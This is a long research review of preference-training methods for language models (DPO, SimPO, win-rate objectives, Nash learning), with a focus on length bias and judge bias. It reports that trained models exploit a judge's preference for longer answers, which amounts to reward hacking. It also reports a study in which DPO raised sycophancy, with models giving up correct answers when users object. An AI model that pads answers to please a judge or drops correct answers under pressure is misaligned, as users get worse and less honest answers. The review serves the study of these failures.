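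In another run on HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while the penalised model's win rate kept rising for two passes and ended higher. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploited GPT-4's preference for longer answers and then failed to learn subtler features of good answers.

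Park and colleagues also used the trained policies as reward models. On the training pairs, the implicit reward had little relation to length. On the policies' own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of its variance, even for models trained with the penalty. They conclude that DPO, like reinforcement learning, goes wrong on responses unlike those in its training data. However, some of this correlation arises because the implicit reward adds up log ratios over tokens. When a policy samples a token, the expected log ratio at that step is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The sum therefore tends to grow with length whether or not the policy has learned to favour longer answers.

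SamPO, a method from Lu and colleagues, changes the sum itself. It randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, and adds up only those. In the earlier example, the longer response would contribute 100 tokens at 0.015, totalling 1.5, and the shorter one would keep its total of 2.

To find out whether the loss was at fault, they took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each set and averaged its scores on five benchmarks, including mathematics and instruction following. The two losses did about equally well when the preferred responses were longer, with DPO scoring 51.0 and SamPO 50.8. When they were shorter, the SamPO model scored 49.7, the same as before training, while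 the DPO model fell to 40.6.

Both losses used the same labels, so the nine-point difference must come from the choice of loss. The uniform shift $\varepsilon$ suggests an explanation. When every winner is shorter, the easiest way to lower the loss is to make all tokens less likely, which could damage the model's writing in general. The experiment is good evidence that DPO handles length badly, but it measured accuracy, not answer length.

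### Dividing by length

Another remedy is to replace the sum with an average. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also removed the reference policy, so that a response's reward is its average log-probability per token:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y\mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)\big].$$

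The margin $\gamma$ is how far the winner's score should exceed the loser's. Without a reference policy, the division by length is essential. Log-probabilities are negative, so simply summing them penalises long responses, and training has to inflate their probabilities for a longer winner to score above a shorter loser. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model produced long, repetitive text. For a version of Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%.

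DPO's reference policy provides some of the same protection as SimPO's division by length, because a long response is improbable under both the trained and reference policies, and the ratio of the two probabilities starts at one for every response. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for ordinary SimPO. Meng and colleagues caution that this correlation does not determine how much a model writes, and DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

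The training pairs also affected length. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of its own responses, labelled by a small ranking model. Its answers averaged 1,899 characters before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. When Gemma 2 9B was trained with SimPO on labels from a stronger reward model, its average rose from 1,571 to 1,833. Answers can therefore get shorter under DPO, which sums log-probabilities over tokens, and longer under SimPO, which averages them.

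Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, offers a theoretical reason for the division. She assumes that a language model acting as judge multiplies a response's true reward $r^{\star}$ by its length, and that the policy should represent the true reward by its average log-probability:

$$r_{\mathrm{LM}}(x,y) = |y|\,r^{\star}(x,y), \qquad r^{\star}(x,y) = \frac{\log \pi^{\star}(y\mid x)}{|y|}.$$

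Putting the second expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives SimPO's loss without its margin and with $\beta = 1$. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and says she worked backwards from the answer. The two equations together also imply $\log \pi^{\star} = r_{\mathrm{LM}}$. A model generates text according to its total log-probability, so a policy that satisfied both equations would still generate text according to the judge's length-biased score.

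Lu and colleagues compared the three remedies with DPO. The table gives the average length of the responses in tokens.

| Model and training data | Before | DPO | SamPO | Length penalty | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | 339 | 250 | 336 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 375 | 377 | 375 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF | – | 250 | 113 | 246 | 15 |
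| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | – | 54 | 70 | 47 | 32 |

No remedy worked equally well everywhere. The length penalty removed all the growth in response length on Tulu 2 but barely shortened DPO's responses on HH-RLHF. SamPO more than halved response length on HH-RLHF but produced longer summaries than DPO on TL;DR. Llama 3's responses did not lengthen under DPO, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the preference training the model had already received from Meta.

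SimPO's 15-token replies on HH-RLHF often left out necessary content. In one case, where the preferred reply in the data offered to provide links, SimPO's entire reply was "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's replies to those of the starting model 79% of the time.

In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) trace this kind of failure to the division by length. They conjecture that a model's average uncertainty per token falls as a coherent response gets longer, and observed this trend in two base models on UltraFeedback. If so, cutting a response short lowers its average log-probability. Suppose the average is −0.9 for a losing response of 200 tokens and −1.0 for its first 100. A model that learns to stop halfway lowers the losing response's score, as the loss requires, without learning what was wrong with the response.

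Their proof depends on the conjecture. The losing texts in a stored dataset have fixed lengths, so training can only make the model more likely to stop early when it writes something similar. The evidence that models do this is mostly indirect, such as SimPO's tendency to produce terse outputs.

Gupta and colleagues counter the problem by penalising the probability of the end-of-response token in each response shorter than the longest one to the same prompt. Larger penalties produced longer answers, and a moderate one gave the best results. They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds, generating new responses in each. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo reached 60.3%, but its length-controlled win rate was 52.2%. The gap grew from 1.3 points after the first round to 8.1 after the third, so some of the later gains probably came from longer answers.

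### When style identifies the winner

Correcting for length leaves all other differences between winning and losing responses in place. These differences can be very regular when developers make preference pairs by having a large model write every winner and a smaller one write every loser, with no judge comparing them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes this cheap method, and *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, combines such pairs with others labelled by a GPT model.

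If model $C$ writes all the winners and model $R$ all the losers, the implicit reward that best explains the labels is $\log\big(p_C(y\mid x)/p_R(y\mid x)\big)$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. The ideal DPO policy is then

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A response gains probability if it is more likely under $C$ than under $R$, whether the difference comes from accuracy, length or the use of headings.

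In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single stylistic feature $f$ identifies the winner in such data. If the two models use the feature in shares $p_f(C)$ and $p_f(R)$ of their responses, guessing from that feature alone is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|p_f(C) - p_f(R)\big|.$$

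For instance, if one model uses headings in 70% of its responses and the other in 30%, the guess is right 70% of the time. More data from the same two models does not change this figure.

Length was an obvious clue in some of their datasets. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. But in the pairs from large and small Olmo 2 models, the larger model's response was longer less than half the time, and the median difference was at most eight characters.

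To look for clues other than length, Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features, such as bold type and hash signs, in answers to school mathematics problems. A simple classifier using these features ranked a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for an Olmo 2 pair with nearly equal lengths, and 100% of the time for another pair chosen as an extreme case. Guessing would give 50%.

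All their training runs used a version of DPO that divides by length. A small Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average across four benchmarks when it trained on the original data, which came from many models and a language-model judge. With data from single pairs of models, it lost 0.1 points on average. In the wider set of runs, the trained models ranked the winner above the loser about 27% more often in the single-pair data, so a better fit to the labels accompanied worse performance. (Zhang and Ranganath prove a related result, that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate.)

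The classifier shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the models used it. Curci and colleagues considered it impractical to alter the stylistic features directly in such varied data, so they drew responses from nine models, again without a judge. This gave better average results than single pairs for three of the four models they trained, though the results were still well below those from the judged data.

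A trait can pass from one model to another even when it is not visible in the preference pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and followed each with 11 different objections, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself. The rate for Olmo 3 7B rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after.

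Most of the increase came from pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the winning response and Qwen3-0.6B the losing one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the winners and losers reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic on this test, so other differences that come with size may explain part of this relationship.

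The preference pairs looked harmless. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 contained a factual correction by the user, and none of these showed the model giving in. Winning responses agreed with the user's position slightly less often than losing ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one of the two responses accepted a false premise, that response won 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour did not reduce it.

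Six other losses that contrast winners with losers, including SimPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Training the model only to imitate the winners raised it less than half as much as DPO did. The contrast between the two models therefore matters more than the winning texts alone, and dividing by length, as SimPO does, does not remove its effect.

### How much comes from the loss

None of these experiments varies both the labels and the loss and measures answer length. The best estimates of the loss's share of the length increase come from keeping the labels fixed and changing the sum over tokens in the loss. On Tulu 2, DPO added 110 tokens and SamPO added 77, so down-sampling removed 30% of the increase. On HH-RLHF it removed more than half, whatever the length before training, but on TL;DR it made the summaries longer. These estimates are rough because sampling tokens also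 adds noise and shrinks the reward gaps.

Other experiments keep the loss fixed and change the labels. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, GPT-4o relabelled a set of responses whose original labels always favoured the larger model. DPO on the new labels produced answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on the old ones.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a term to the DPO loss for each annotator's preference for responses at least 1.5 times as long as the alternative, and estimates that preference during training. On MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people, this removed about half of DPO's lengthening without reducing judged quality. The other half could come from the token sum, from smaller differences in length, or from longer answers that really were better.

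Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone are not enough to settle that last possibility. Adding a constant to the reward of every long response and subtracting it from every annotator's bias leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Some of the added length seems to be useful. *Olmo 3* reports that controlling length during DPO made answers much shorter, with some loss of performance. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, ordinary DPO outperformed a length-regularised version, particularly in mathematics and coding.

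The labels therefore seem to determine whether responses get longer or shorter, while the loss affects by how much. On Tulu 2, the clearest case, the token sum accounts for roughly 30% of the growth. The other 70% comes from the labels, which reflect any legitimate preference for fuller answers, and from the strength of the optimisation. The results on HH-RLHF and TL;DR differ too much for that split to hold in general.

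## The argument that win rate is the only grounded measure

A model's DPO loss can fall while its answers merely get longer, so developers need another measure of whether preference training has worked. Researchers have used the average reward, the share of preference pairs in the dataset that the model ranks correctly, and the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath argue that only the win rate, or a close variant of it, follows from the preference data without further assumptions. They propose analyzing every training method by how directly it optimizes win rate.

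### Two conditions on a measure

The argument starts from the four parts of preference data: the prompts, the two sources of responses and the judge's preferences. The prompts and the judge together are treated as the environment in which a model has to do well. A measure takes the model, this environment and an anchor, and returns a number. In this argument, a measure is grounded if it meets two conditions.

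Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with a single prompt $x$, a model that always gives the response $y$, and an anchor that always gives $y_0$. The measure must then equal $h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$, so a response that the judge is more likely to prefer gets a higher score. Without this condition, a model could score well even if the judge rarely preferred its response to $y_0$. The condition does not specify $h$ because the data do not determine whether raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% is worth as much as raising it from 89% to 99%.

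Prevalence-consistency extends this to models that give many different responses. If a model behaves like $\pi_1$ in a share $a$ of its responses and like $\pi_2$ in the rest, its score $\phi$ must be the weighted average

$$\phi\big(a\,\pi_1 + (1-a)\,\pi_2\big) = a\,\phi(\pi_1) + (1-a)\,\phi(\pi_2).$$

The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of anchors. If a measure breaks the rule for models, it weights responses by something other than how often the model generates them. Ranking accuracy does this, since a model can rank the better of two stored responses first and almost never generate either. If a measure breaks the rule for prompts, a rare type of question can dominate the result. If it breaks the rule for anchors, it no longer compares the model with the chosen opponent.

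Zhang and Ranganath prove that only one form of measure meets both conditions:

$$\mathrm{WinRate}_h(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Any distribution over responses is a mixture of policies that each give one fixed response, and distributions over prompts and opponents can be split up the same way. Prevalence-consistency therefore makes a model's score an average of the scores for each combination of prompt, response and opponent, weighted by how often each occurs. Preference-consistency sets each of these scores to $h(P)$. Zhang and Ranganath call the result the $h$-win rate, which is the ordinary win rate when $h(P) = P$.

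The averaging rule is the more debatable condition. Someone who asks for a story idea ten times may want ten different ideas, but a measure that follows the rule gives no credit for variety. If one idea beats the anchor more often than any other, a model that repeats it every time gets the highest score. The rule also excludes measures that put extra weight on a model's worst prompts. Variety and reliability are reasonable aims, but they come from the developer rather than the labels, and Zhang and Ranganath claim only that win rate is what the labels support.

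The theorem also covers some methods that seem to be exceptions. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a model writes $N$ responses and a scorer keeps one, so an evaluation should count only the response the user sees. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) treats the selected response as the policy's output and measures its win rate against a reference policy. According to the paper, this needs no Bradley–Terry assumption, but the data must determine the judge's preferences for the responses being compared.

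### The family of win-rate objectives

If the $h$-win rate is the right measure, the obvious way to train is to maximise it. Zhang and Ranganath call this win-rate optimisation. A developer has to choose $h$, the anchor and a way to estimate the judge's preferences, and most combinations had no name before their paper. Adding the usual KL penalty gives the solution

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[h(P(y\succ y_0\mid x))\big]\Big),$$

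which is the earlier RLHF solution with the average of $h$ in place of the reward.

Ordinary RLHF belongs to this family, with $h$ as the logit, $h(P) = \log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$, which turns a probability into log-odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of $y$ beating $y_0$ are $r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)$. Averaging over the anchor $y_0$ subtracts the same amount from every response to a prompt, so the optimal policy is the same as when maximizing the reward alone. The models that wrote much longer answers after PPO were therefore already trained on a form of win rate.

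The choice of $h$ determines which improvements count most. The table shows how much the score rises under three choices of $h$ when the chance of winning increases by ten percentage points from different starting levels.

| Rise in the chance of winning | $h(P)=P$ | $h(P)=\log P$ | $h(P)=\mathrm{logit}\,P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 11% | 0.10 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
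| 89% to 99% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.50 |

The logarithm mainly rewards avoiding near-certain defeats, while the logit also strongly rewards turning likely wins into near-certain ones. Suppose one response beats half of the anchor's responses with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.4, while a second response beats all of them with probability 0.7. The second has a slightly higher ordinary win rate, 70% against 69.5%, but the first scores much higher on the logit version, with average log-odds of about 2.1 against 0.85. Both measures are grounded, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

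This disagreement cannot arise under Bradley–Terry. The response with the highest score then has the best chance against every opponent, so it is optimal for every increasing $h$ and every anchor. Zhang and Ranganath prove this for training without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, $h$ matters even under Bradley–Terry. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses, A and B, equally often, and a judge prefers A with probability 0.8. With $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy as the anchor, the optimal policy produces A 57% of the time if $h(P) = P$ and 80% of the time if $h$ is the logit.

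The estimate of the judge's preferences matters too. RLHF estimates them by fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed that when the true preferences don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, this method finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

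That weighting can produce a preference nobody has. Suppose judges prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. Against an anchor that produces all three equally often, each has a win rate of 50%. If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the fitted reward model also scores the responses equally. But if it contains ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the fitted scores rank A first, C second and B last. RLHF would then push the policy towards A only because the dataset contains more comparisons of A with B.

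A perfect Bradley–Terry fit isn't evidence that the preferences were judged well. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two separate distributions. Pairs can therefore fit perfectly even if no one judged them, for example when a large model's response is always labeled the winner and a small model's the loser.

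### When the anchor also learns

A fixed anchor can make a model look better than it is. In the cycle above, a policy that always writes A wins 70% of the time against an anchor that always writes B, but only 30% against one that always writes C. Zhang and Ranganath therefore extend the family to games in which the anchor is a second model that is also trained to improve its own win rate.

The best-known example is Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses $h(P) = P$ and usually a KL penalty. One player's gain is then the other's loss, and the goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) explains that, without the penalty, the resulting policy wins at least half the time against any other model that gives one response. In the cycle, it writes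 each of the three responses a third of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that such mixing is unavoidable when no single response has majority support against the others.

Zhang and Ranganath see no reason to limit these games to $h(P) = P$. With $h(P) = \log P$, for instance, the players' gains and losses no longer cancel. If one player's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, its score rises by 0.18 and the other's falls by 0.22. They argue that matching people's preferences is not inherently zero-sum.

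*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that NLHF is too pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for an adversarial opponent. A model in ordinary use does not face an opponent that searches for responses to beat it. But developers do not always know which models theirs will compete with, and a guarantee against all of them means they don't have to guess.

Another argument for the game concerns disagreement between users. Win rates measure how many people prefer a response, but not how much those people gain from it. Suppose 60% of users rate response X at 0.5 and Y at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40% rate X at 0 and Y at 1. Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model in which a rating gap of 0.2 corresponds to log-odds of 2. X then wins about 53% of comparisons, although its average rating is 0.30 and Y's is 0.58. X could win just as often if everyone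 preferred it very slightly, so one comparison from each user cannot distinguish the two situations.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can lower average satisfaction. They define distortion as the highest average rating any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average rating of the policy that training produces. Their bounds depend on $\kappa$, the log-odds that correspond to a full-scale rating gap, which is 10 in the example. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about $\kappa/2$. NLHF achieves this limit, while RLHF's worst case is at least about $\kappa$. When the policy must also stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, NLHF keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$, and can be unbounded if the two responses in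 a pair come from correlated draws. In this analysis, DPO is equivalent to RLHF.

Without a KL limit, the version of RLHF that Gölz and colleagues studied chooses the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons in the data, which amounts to maximising the win rate against a fixed anchor. Their result therefore favours the game over a fixed anchor, at least for avoiding the worst outcomes, though the bounds don't show which method works better for a typical group of users. The bounds also show that even the best method based on comparisons alone can fall far short of satisfying users on average, so being grounded in the data is not enough to make win rate the right goal.

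### Correspondence and consistency

Zhang and Ranganath identify two advantages of training directly on a win rate. The first, win-rate correspondence, means that any change that improves the training objective also improves the $h$-win rate. The second, win-rate consistency, means that the policy that optimises the objective has the highest possible $h$-win rate. A method that maximises the $h$-win rate has both properties because the objective and the measure are the same.

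A KL penalty weakens both guarantees. An improvement in the objective must then either raise the $h$-win rate or bring the policy closer to the reference policy. The optimal policy has the highest $h$-win rate among policies that diverge no further from the reference than it does.

DPO lacks correspondence, partly because it trains on stored pairs. Suppose the reference policy writes A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. The judge follows a Bradley–Terry model, preferring A to B and B to C with probability 0.8 each, and so A to C with probability 0.94. The dataset compares only A with B. Training with $\beta = 1$ then moves the policy to 20% A, 5% B and 75% C. A is now four times as likely as B, which matches the judge's odds, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50, its minimum on this data. But the policy now mostly writes C, the worst response, and its win rate against the reference policy falls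 from 50% to 32%. The policy has also moved away from the reference, so DPO lacks even the weaker guarantee that applies with a KL penalty.

Including C in the data would remove this failure, but a lower DPO loss still would not always mean a higher win rate. In the case with only A and B, equally likely at the start, the loss is lowest when the policy writes A 80% of the time, which gives a win rate of 59% against the starting policy. Writing A 95% of the time would raise the win rate to 63.5% but also raise the loss from 0.50 to 0.64. The loss measures how well the policy's implicit reward predicts the judge's choices, and a policy can win more often by favoring the preferred response more strongly than the judge does.

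DPO can still be consistent. If Bradley–Terry holds and the pairs cover the relevant responses, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the policy concentrates on the best response. The problem arises before training reaches that optimum, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend saving several versions of the model during DPO training and choosing the one with the highest win rate rather than the lowest loss.

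### Training only on the winners

A simpler approach is a form of supervised fine-tuning that discards the losing responses and trains the model to imitate the winners. The judge preferred each winner to an alternative, but some winners are mediocre, because a mediocre response wins whenever it is compared with a worse one or the judge makes an unusual choice. The model learns to reproduce these responses in proportion to how often they won.

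Zhang and Ranganath derive exactly how much this improves the win rate when both responses in each pair come from the same starting model. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats another response drawn from that model. A response appears among the winners in proportion to how often the model writes it and how often it wins, so perfect imitation gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{win}}(y\mid x) = 2\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,w(y).$$

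The factor of 2 makes the probabilities add up to one, because the average of $w$ is one half. For a single prompt, the new policy's win rate against the starting model is the average of $w$ under the new distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{win}}}[w] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2] = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(w).$$

For several prompts, the gain is the average of this variance term over the prompts.

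If A and B are equally frequent and A is preferred with probability 0.8, A is compared with another copy of A half the time and with B the other half. Its average chance of winning is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$, and B's is 0.35. The variance of these chances is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, so the fine-tuned model's win rate against the starting model is $0.5 + 2 \times 0.0225 = 0.545$. The fine-tuned model writes A in 65% of cases. A model that always wrote A would win 65% of the time against the starting model, so imitating the winners achieves less than a third of the possible gain.

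More data would not help, since 54.5% is the result of perfect imitation. Unlike RLHF and DPO, the method has no penalty to relax, so it lacks consistency. It also lacks correspondence, because fitting the winners better can lower the win rate. A policy that already wrote A 95% of the time would fit the winners better if it went back to 65%, but its win rate against the starting model would fall from 63.5% to 54.5%.

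The gain is smaller still when good responses are rare. If the starting model writes A only once in 20 responses, perfect imitation of the winners gives a win rate of 50.9%, although always writing A would give 78.5%. Even in the most favourable case, where the judge always picks the better response and no two responses are equally good, the win rate cannot exceed two-thirds, because each winner is only the better of two samples from the starting model.

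Because the gain depends on the variance, Zhang and Ranganath suggest making the responses more diverse before collecting labels. Developers can also repeat the procedure with new pairs from the fine-tuned model. In the example with equal frequencies, a second round raises A's share from 65% to 79% and the win rate against the original model to 58.6%.

### Why the better objective often did worse

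Zhang and Ranganath tested these ideas with Pythia-2.8b on two datasets, comparing win-rate optimisation with the alternatives across different choices of $h$ and $\beta$. Win-rate optimisation did worse than its theoretical advantages had suggested. The final win rate was more closely related to how well a training run had optimised its objective than to which objective it used.

The case of A and B suggests why optimisation is hard. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of writing A. The gradient of the win rate with respect to the log-odds of A is $0.3\,p(1-p)$. This is 0.075 when A and B are equally likely but only 0.003 when the policy writes A once in 100 responses, so the training signal is 25 times weaker where the policy most needs to change. In practice, the policy may not sample A for many updates. DPO's initial update is equally strong in both cases, because the dataset already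 contains A and the loss measures change relative to the reference policy.

This helps explain how an objective with weaker guarantees can produce a better model. Zhang and Ranganath advise developers who train directly on win rate to train several times from different random seeds. They suggest researchers look for methods that are easier to optimise and still track win rate closely.

Other researchers' results do not all favour DPO. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) cites several studies in which DPO was less effective than RLHF with a separate reward model. If a run's success depends heavily on how well the optimisation goes, we would expect teams with different software, models and amounts of tuning to get conflicting results. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) introduced a game-theoretic method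 that consistently outperformed existing versions of both RLHF and NLHF with the same amount of compute, which also suggests room for improvement.

Zhang and Ranganath used the same model to relabel the training pairs and to score the trained models' responses to 100 test prompts. This judge was 68.8% accurate on preference data, and they made its preference probabilities more extreme before using it. With so few prompts, chance alone could shift a win rate by several percentage points, so small differences between objectives deserve little weight.

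Using one judge for both tasks makes sense for studying optimisation. If the labels and the final score came from different judges, a low win rate could reflect their disagreement rather than a failure of training. But the same design makes it impossible to detect a bias in the judge. If the judge favoured longer answers, it would have put that preference into the labels and then given higher scores to models that had learned it. Zhang and Ranganath did not test for this. They mention length only when they cite Singhal and colleagues' work and when they give a 512-token limit on inputs.

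## What a win-rate objective does with a biased judge

Zhang and Ranganath's experiments could not have revealed a bias in the judge, because the same judge both labelled the training pairs and scored the finished models. The damage from such a bias can be calculated in an invented example, where the true quality of each answer is known.

### A padded answer and a concise one

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and scores each response by its quality plus 0.5 for every hundred tokens. A concise answer has quality 1 and 100 tokens, for a score of 1.5. A padded answer has quality 0.5 and 300 tokens, for a score of 2. The gap of 0.5 gives the padded answer a 62% chance of winning. A judge that scored only quality would choose the padded answer 38% of the time.

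Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest win rate always writes the padded answer. The theorem that win rate is the only grounded measure does not correct for this bias, because it takes the judge's preferences as given. By that measure the padded answer is better, and judging it worse requires a standard of quality from outside the comparisons.

A KL penalty softens the result. Let the reference policy write the two answers equally often, let it also serve as the anchor, and set $\beta = 0.1$. The padded answer meets a copy of itself half the time and the concise answer the other half, so it wins 56% of the time, while the concise answer wins 44%. Under plain win rate, training multiplies the odds of the padded answer by

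$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{0.561-0.439}{0.1}\Big) \approx 3.4,$$

which raises its share from 50% to 77%. Under the logit version, the two answers differ by 0.5 in average log-odds, the odds grow by a factor of $e^{5} \approx 148$, and the share exceeds 99%.

| Training objective | Share of padded answers | Win rate against the reference, biased judge | Win rate against the reference, quality-only judge | Average quality |
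|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| $h(P)=P$ | 77% | 53% | 47% | 0.61 |
| $h(P)=\log P$ | 92% | 55% | 45% | 0.54 |
| $h(P)=\mathrm{logit}\,P$ | 99% | 56% | 44% | 0.50 |

All three versions raise the measured win rate and lower quality. The choice of $h$ changes how strongly training favours the padded answer, but an increasing $h$ can't reverse the order of two probabilities.

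Zhang and Ranganath credit Azar and colleagues with showing, in 2023, that ordinary RLHF is the logit version. Azar and colleagues also proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), named after the choice $h(P)=P$. The versions measure reward on different scales, so the table does not show that this choice is better. Plain win rate with $\beta = 0.024$ also gives 99% padded answers, and the logit version with $\beta = 0.41$ gives 77%. A developer who lowers $\beta$ for as long as the measured win rate keeps rising will end up with the padded answer under either version.

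Plain win rate does have the advantage of being bounded, since a probability cannot exceed one. A score that grows with length can increase without limit, and for some length distributions no finite optimum exists. Under plain win rate, training can multiply the probability of a response by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so the average length stays finite. With $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is about 22,000, which still permits a great deal of padding.

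### Changing the anchor

The next table shows whether changing the anchor, for instance to one whose answers are already long, can cancel the judge's bias. It keeps the same reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$ and varies only the anchor.

| Anchor | Padded answer wins | Concise answer wins | Padded share, plain win rate | Padded share, logit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers equally often | 56% | 44% | 77% | 99% |
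| Always the concise answer | 62% | 50% | 77% | 99% |
| Always the padded answer | 50% | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| A much stronger answer (score 4) | 12% | 8% | 61% | 99% |
| A much weaker answer (score −1) | 95% | 92% | 57% | 99% |

A judge that adds a bonus for length to its rating of quality still gives each response a single score, so its preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model as well as unbiased ones would. Under that model, the higher-scoring response does better against every opponent. The padded answer therefore does better whichever anchor is used, and without a KL penalty every anchor leads to the same policy.

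With a KL penalty and plain win rate, an opponent that nearly always wins or nearly always loses shrinks the difference in win rate between the two answers, so the policy stays closer to the reference. A developer could get the same effect by raising $\beta$, which would weaken the judge's sound preferences as much as its biases. In the logit version, the opponent's score cancels out, so the choice of opponent makes no difference.

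### Training against a learning opponent

In Nash learning, the anchor is a second learner. Without a KL penalty, if one response beats each of the others more than half the time, the equilibrium is always to give that response. The padded answer beats the others this often, so both learners write it. Leaving ties aside, the equilibrium mixes responses only if every response loses to some other, which requires a cycle of preferences. A uniform preference for length ranks responses from shortest to longest, so it cannot create a cycle by itself.

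With $\beta = 0.1$, 77% of answers at the example's equilibrium are padded, the same share as when training against the fixed reference policy. The shares match because the padded answer's win rate is 12 percentage points higher than the concise answer's, whatever mixture of the two the opponent writes.

Where judges' other preferences form a cycle, a taste for length can have no effect on average length or a very large one, depending on the cycle's direction. Suppose answers A, B and C have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and that on content alone judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. In equilibrium, each answer appears a third of the time. If a taste for length adds 0.5 per hundred tokens to the scores, A still beats B and B still beats C, with probability 0.59 each, and C beats A with probability 0.86. B now appears 68% of the time and the other two 16% each, so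 the average length remains 200 tokens. But if the cycle runs the other way, with A preferred to C, C to B and B to A, the same taste reverses the preference for A over C. C then beats both other answers and is the only one that appears in equilibrium, so the average length rises to 300 tokens.

Developers often approximate the game by training in rounds. After each round, the newly trained policy becomes both the next opponent and the next reference policy. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the share of padded answers rises from 50% to 77%, then 92%, then 98%. Each round's penalty limits only the change made in that round, so no penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original model over all the rounds.

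### Errors that the objective removes

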